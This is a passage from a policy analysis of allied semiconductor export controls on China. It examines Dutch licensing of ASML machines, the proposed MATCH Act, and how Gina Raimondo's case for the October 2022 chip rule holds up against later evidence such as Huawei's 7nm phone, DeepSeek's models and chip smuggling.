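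The Dutch rule took effect on September 1, 2023. Schreinemacher had told parliament in March that it would cover only specific technologies and was meant to prevent undesirable uses such as military applications, avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The rule covered the more advanced immersion machines, some deposition equipment, and pellicles (the thin films that protect EUV masks) and the machines that make them. It also covered related software and technology. Exporters needed a licence to send these goods anywhere outside the European Union.

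CSIS had expected the Dutch to rely on an EU provision about weapons of mass destruction, and thought the United States had stressed nuclear weapons in the October 7 rule partly to help them do so. The Dutch instead used a provision that lets a member state control exports on public security grounds. They could therefore act without the agreement of other EU members and without accepting the American argument that advanced chipmaking in itself contributes to weapons of mass destruction.

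The Dutch and Japanese rules applied to more destinations than the October 7 rule but to fewer activities. They controlled named products, and neither had an equivalent of the American control on every item bound for an advanced fab, the control on all supplies to Chinese toolmakers, or the limit on what citizens could do abroad. Neither government published a presumption of denial for China, so a Dutch official could weigh a particular sale and approve it.

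The Dutch rule also left out some immersion machines that could help make advanced chips. It covered only those with an overlay error, the misalignment between one printed layer and another, of 1.5 nanometres or less. ASML said that this included its NXT:2000i and later models, but not the older 1970i and 1980i. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres to its own list. US law normally did not apply to sales of a foreign machine to China if controlled American parts made up 25 percent or less of its value. BIS cut that share to zero for these machines when they were going to advanced logic fabs, so one American part was enough to bring a machine under US law. It exempted machines from countries that controlled the same equipment themselves, which included Japan but not the Netherlands.

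ASML had argued against broad restrictions before the agreement. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned in January 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy them. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American controls in December 2022 and called Japan's rule an abuse of export controls. Three days after the Dutch published their regulation, Beijing announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It cited national security, but the timing suggested a response to the allied controls.

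### Allied controls in 2026

The Dutch have since brought more of the controls under their own law. In September 2024 they began to require licences for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. They added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. When the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made chip tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan because both had their own controls.

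A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, could end this arrangement. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on chipmaking equipment and servicing. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to those allies' equipment. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the targets include immersion machines and support for equipment already in China. Limits on support would affect fabs that bought their machines legally, because the machines need regular maintenance and spare parts.

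On November 18, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Eight days later the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his priority was to have the measure removed from the annual US defence bill, because its inclusion made it much more likely to pass. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the measure "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised serious concerns, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state outlets with an interest in playing up a split between allies, but Stanciuc's report supports their account of the Dutch position. The Netherlands still has its own controls on Dutch machines,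 but it objects to Washington deciding which of them may go to China.

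## Raimondo's case for the rule, tested against its early effects

Raimondo left the launch of the October 7 rule to her subordinates, but within weeks she was defending it herself. She gave her fullest defense on November 30, 2022, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on the U.S. Competitiveness*, she called the new controls "strategic" and "targeted". She said earlier controls had been "reactive" because they tried to contain China after it had obtained American technology. Ambrose (2022), in *Raimondo Spells Out Biden's Strategy for Competing with China*, noted that her aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible" echoed Sullivan's speech in September. Her argument consists of five claims, some better supported than others.

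### Military and civilian buyers

Raimondo told the MIT audience that the restricted chips train large AI models and power China's advanced military and surveillance systems. *China 'crystal clear' it will use computer chips 'to harm us'* (Boak, 2022) quotes her as saying China would also use the technology for cyberattacks.

Many of the Chinese companies that buy AI chips are commercial, so a ban on selling to all of them seems far too broad a response to a military problem. A narrower rule would restrict only military buyers.

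The United States had already tried to cut off one military buyer, the National University of Defense Technology, in 2015. In CSIS's October 2022 analysis, Gregory Allen wrote that the ban ended Intel's direct sales of high-end Xeon processors to the university but did not stop shell companies from buying on its behalf, and the university went on to build new supercomputers with the latest Xeons. He concluded that, because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, the United States had to choose between supplying both the military and civilian sectors and supplying neither.

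The Intel case is good evidence that a ban on named buyers fails when others in the same country can still buy the goods. It is weaker evidence for a national ban, because shell companies can also operate outside China. A military laboratory needs far fewer chips than a national AI industry, so smuggling on a scale too small to help the industry much could still supply the laboratory. The rule was therefore better suited to limiting China's total AI computing power than to the purpose Raimondo stressed, which was keeping chips from China's armed forces.

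In November 2025 she went further and said China had essentially no private sector, because the military could have whatever companies developed. Taken literally, that is an argument against selling China any useful chip, but she never drew that conclusion. In December 2023 she said Nvidia could sell AI chips to China for commercial uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia's AI Chips to China*. She ruled out only the most powerful chips, which would let China train "frontier models". Her case therefore depended on the best chips giving China something it could not get from a larger number of weaker ones.

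### Whether denial preserves a lead

Critics had warned before the rule came out that restrictions would build up China's own chip industry. Nvidia made about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate Allen cited. Chinese designers could not match the performance of Nvidia's chips, so they won few customers and lacked the revenue to catch up. If Washington blocked Nvidia's sales, Chinese designers would get that revenue.

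Carnegie analysts Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher made the related argument that broad limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American suppliers and might do little to slow Chinese innovation. Their ChinaFile article, *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), appeared on the day of Sullivan's speech.

Allen agreed that the argument about Nvidia's revenue was a valid criticism of the August letters, which only stopped chip sales. He thought the October rule answered it by also restricting design software, manufacture abroad, and chipmaking tools and their parts. A Chinese designer might take over Nvidia's customers but would have nowhere to make a competitive chip. It would also have to persuade those customers to give up CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers relied on.

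Estevez gave a different reply in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said Beijing had planned since 2015 to learn foreign technology, undercut the market and take it over, so continued sales would only have helped China until it no longer needed them.

Allen's reply holds only if the manufacturing controls work. In October 2022 he expected them to be a "devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips, though he saw that Chinese companies had been buying equipment far faster than demand justified. They had time to buy more because the Dutch and Japanese limits took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones. In the first quarter of 2024 China still accounted for 49 percent of ASML's system sales, but many of those machines went to fabs making older chips, so the figure is a poor measure of advanced capacity.

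### Huawei's phone and China's chip output

On August 29, 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The chip was well beyond the rule's 16/14-nanometre threshold, so many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

However, SMIC's 7-nanometre process, which Bresnick and Sher had described in ChinaFile, was older than the rule. In July 2022 the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips with tools designed for the 14-nanometre node and above. So the phone was not evidence that the rule had provoked a breakthrough. But it showed that the rule had failed to push SMIC backwards, which Allen had described as one of its aims.

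Raimondo told a House committee in September 2023 that she had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. In April 2024 she told CBS's *60 Minutes* that Huawei's chip was "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, which suggests a gap of about five years.

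Later evidence on quantity mostly supports her. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. In a January 2026 letter released by the Office of Representative Amo (2026), members of Congress who opposed the sale of Nvidia's H200 wrote that China still could not produce the advanced chips its AI industry needed, and they credited the controls. They were arguing for a policy, however. By then China also faced several later rounds of American controls as well as the Dutch and Japanese ones, so only part of the shortage can be due to the October 7 rule.

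### DeepSeek and the chips that stayed legal

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that came close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell in China until the October 2023 revision.

DeepSeek's success is therefore strong evidence that the original rule had a gap, but much weaker evidence that denying chips makes no difference. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

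R1 also exposed a weakness that the 2023 revision had not fixed. Reasoning models improve when they do more computing for each answer, which makes chips that run finished models well more valuable, even if they are poor at training. In an April 2025 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, senators told Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, that such models had raised demand for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the revision. The H20 has a computing score of about 2,370, just under the revision's 2,400 threshold.

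American models have since lost much of their lead on tests. Council on Foreign Relations (2025), a report from a task force that Raimondo co-chaired, found that Chinese models narrowed the gap on four major benchmarks by an average of 80 percent in 2024. That is a serious problem for a policy whose stated goal was the largest possible lead. But the gap in performance can be small even when the gap in computing power is large, because researchers can learn from published methods and get more out of each chip.

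### Smuggling and Beijing's own ban

Allen pointed out in 2022 that the original rule let Chinese cloud companies order 10 percent more chips than they needed for data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home. The 2023 revision formally closed this gap, but smuggling continued. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network that had smuggled H200s into China, as senators noted in a letter to Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

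The dispute over enforcement continued in November 2026. Critics blamed Lutnick for failing to prevent the diversion of Nvidia's chips, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent maintained that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). Prosecutions cover only the networks that investigators catch, so they cannot establish how much computing power China has gained through diverted chips.

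Raimondo herself had complained of weak enforcement. In December 2023 she said that BIS had a budget of $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets, and that its work was growing faster than before. Two years later, the Council on Foreign Relations task force concluded that American export controls covered more than the government could enforce.

The H200 provides the most recent evidence on the self-defeat objection. Four months after President Trump allowed its sale to China, Nvidia had not sold any there. Lutnick said Beijing was withholding permission in order to support Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*. Nvidia said Chinese companies had placed orders.

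The orders suggest that Chinese chips still could not meet demand. Beijing's refusal fits the critics' warning that controls would strengthen China's resolve to replace American suppliers, but it fits Estevez's reply equally well, because Beijing had that aim seven years before the rule. The rule probably sped up an existing policy, but nobody can observe how quickly Beijing would have moved without it.

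### Narrow limits and decoupling

Raimondo insisted at MIT that the United States was not trying to decouple its economy from China's. She put annual trade between the two countries at more than $750 billion and said that exports to China supported 750,000 American jobs. When BIS revised the rule in October 2023, she said that "the vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted". In March 2024 she told reporters in Manila that the United States would keep selling China billions of dollars' worth of chips (Gomez, 2024, *'We look at this every day'*).

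China's Commerce Ministry rejected this account. According to Fortune's *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023), the ministry said the revision hindered normal trade, broke international trade rules and threatened supply chains in a highly globalised industry. It also said that American chip companies had suffered "huge losses". The ministry had an obvious interest in saying so, but Allen, who supported the policy, had described its purpose more harshly than Beijing did. He called it "strangling with an intent to kill", aimed at large segments of China's technology industry.

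Both descriptions can be accurate, because the chip limits covered a small share of trade while the controls on fabs and toolmakers were meant to stop a whole industry from advancing. Raimondo's trade figures are evidence against the charge of general decoupling, but not against the charge that Washington was trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking.

A narrow control can also have wide effects if exporters become cautious. *Securing Technological Leadership*, a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, provides the best evidence. It tracks American suppliers from three years before BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists to three years after, and compares them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

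The suppliers also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison group did, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared being held liable if an unlisted customer resold goods to a listed one. The October 7 rule gave exporters a similar reason for caution, because some of its controls depended on what the exporter knew about a buyer's plans.

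### Security and lost revenue

Raimondo spoke most bluntly about the cost to American companies in December 2023, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. "We cannot let China get these chips," she said, a remark Martin (2023) used as a headline. According to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, she acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience were "a little cranky" about losing sales and told them, "Such is life. Protecting our national security matters more than short-term revenue." She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

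Her department did not carry out that threat against the H20. Nvidia had already designed the chip when she spoke, and it stayed legal for the rest of her term.

The serious objection to her position is that revenue pays for research, so lost sales can weaken the technological lead the controls are meant to protect. Raimondo answered that companies would lose the Chinese market anyway. If they were not selling there in ten years, she said, it would be because "China is designing you out". When The Wire China put the objection to Estevez, he too cited her remarks at the forum.

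Nvidia's experience offers little support for the objection. In August 2022 the company warned that it could lose $400 million in sales, about 7 percent of its forecast revenue for the quarter. It soon recovered some of those sales with the A800. Its annual revenue rose from about $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $61 billion the following year, because demand for AI chips grew so fast elsewhere. Nvidia might have earned still more without the rule, but it had plenty of money for research.

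Few suppliers did as well. Crosignani and colleagues studied share prices around 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 American suppliers. They found that, after adjusting for market movements, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar companies, and they did not replace their lost customers with American or allied ones within three years. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, which gives some support to Raimondo's view that the harm was short-term.

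The $130 billion fall in market value reflects what investors expected and is not an estimate of what the October 7 rule cost. The study measured the effects of listing particular companies, mostly before the rule existed. A ban on a class of goods could cost a supplier more, because the supplier could not sell those goods to other Chinese customers instead, or less, if the supplier sells few of them.

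The study's findings on suppliers also bear on the objection that the controls are self-defeating. Listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Crosignani and colleagues cite the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government intervened.

### Investment and the "fool's errand"

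In December 2024, a month before she left office, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS and Science Act, a $53 billion programme to support American chipmaking and research, "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch 2024, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*). Van Gerven (2025), in *US Commerce Secretary*, took her to mean that the restrictions were "largely ineffective". But in excerpts in Ward and Fitch (2024), she added that it was still important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing. She called the controls "speed bumps" and said the way to win was to "out-innovate" China.

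Her priorities had not changed. At MIT she had said that the economic strategy "begins at home" and spent much longer on investment than on export controls. She also still maintained that China's military should not have the best American chips. Her department had issued many new controls earlier that December, and it published the AI Diffusion Rule less than a month after the interview.

Her estimate of how much denial could achieve had changed. A fixed limit is supposed to leave China further and further behind, whereas a speed bump only delays it. The interview therefore contradicts the ambition she had taken over from Sullivan, but not her military argument. It came after Huawei's phone and two years of redesigned chips, so the simplest explanation is that she had adjusted her view to the evidence.

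Investment also has limits as an alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations task force estimated that the Chinese government had spent $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over ten years, more than three times what the US government had spent. The United States is unlikely to win by outspending Beijing with public money. Its advantage is private capital, which supplied $109 billion of the $114 billion invested in American AI in 2024. American AI companies would probably have attracted much of that money without the CHIPS Act. The act's effects are clearer in manufacturing, where Raimondo points to TSMC's production of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chip in Arizona.

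She returned to the subject in November 2025 at the launch of the task force's report. In the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CFR Task Force Report*, an audience member asked whether selling H20s to China would really slow its progress towards making better chips. Raimondo took no position on the H20. She repeated that holding China back was "not a winning strategy", but said that the United States should still deny it the most advanced chips, working with allies and in a "precision way". Later she spoke of using export controls "to slow down China".

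Two years after telling chip executives "such is life" about lost revenue, Raimondo had softened her position. She said that denying American companies revenue was "a bad thing" and a reason to keep controls from becoming too broad. She was also "certain we didn't get it right every time", but did not say which decisions she meant.
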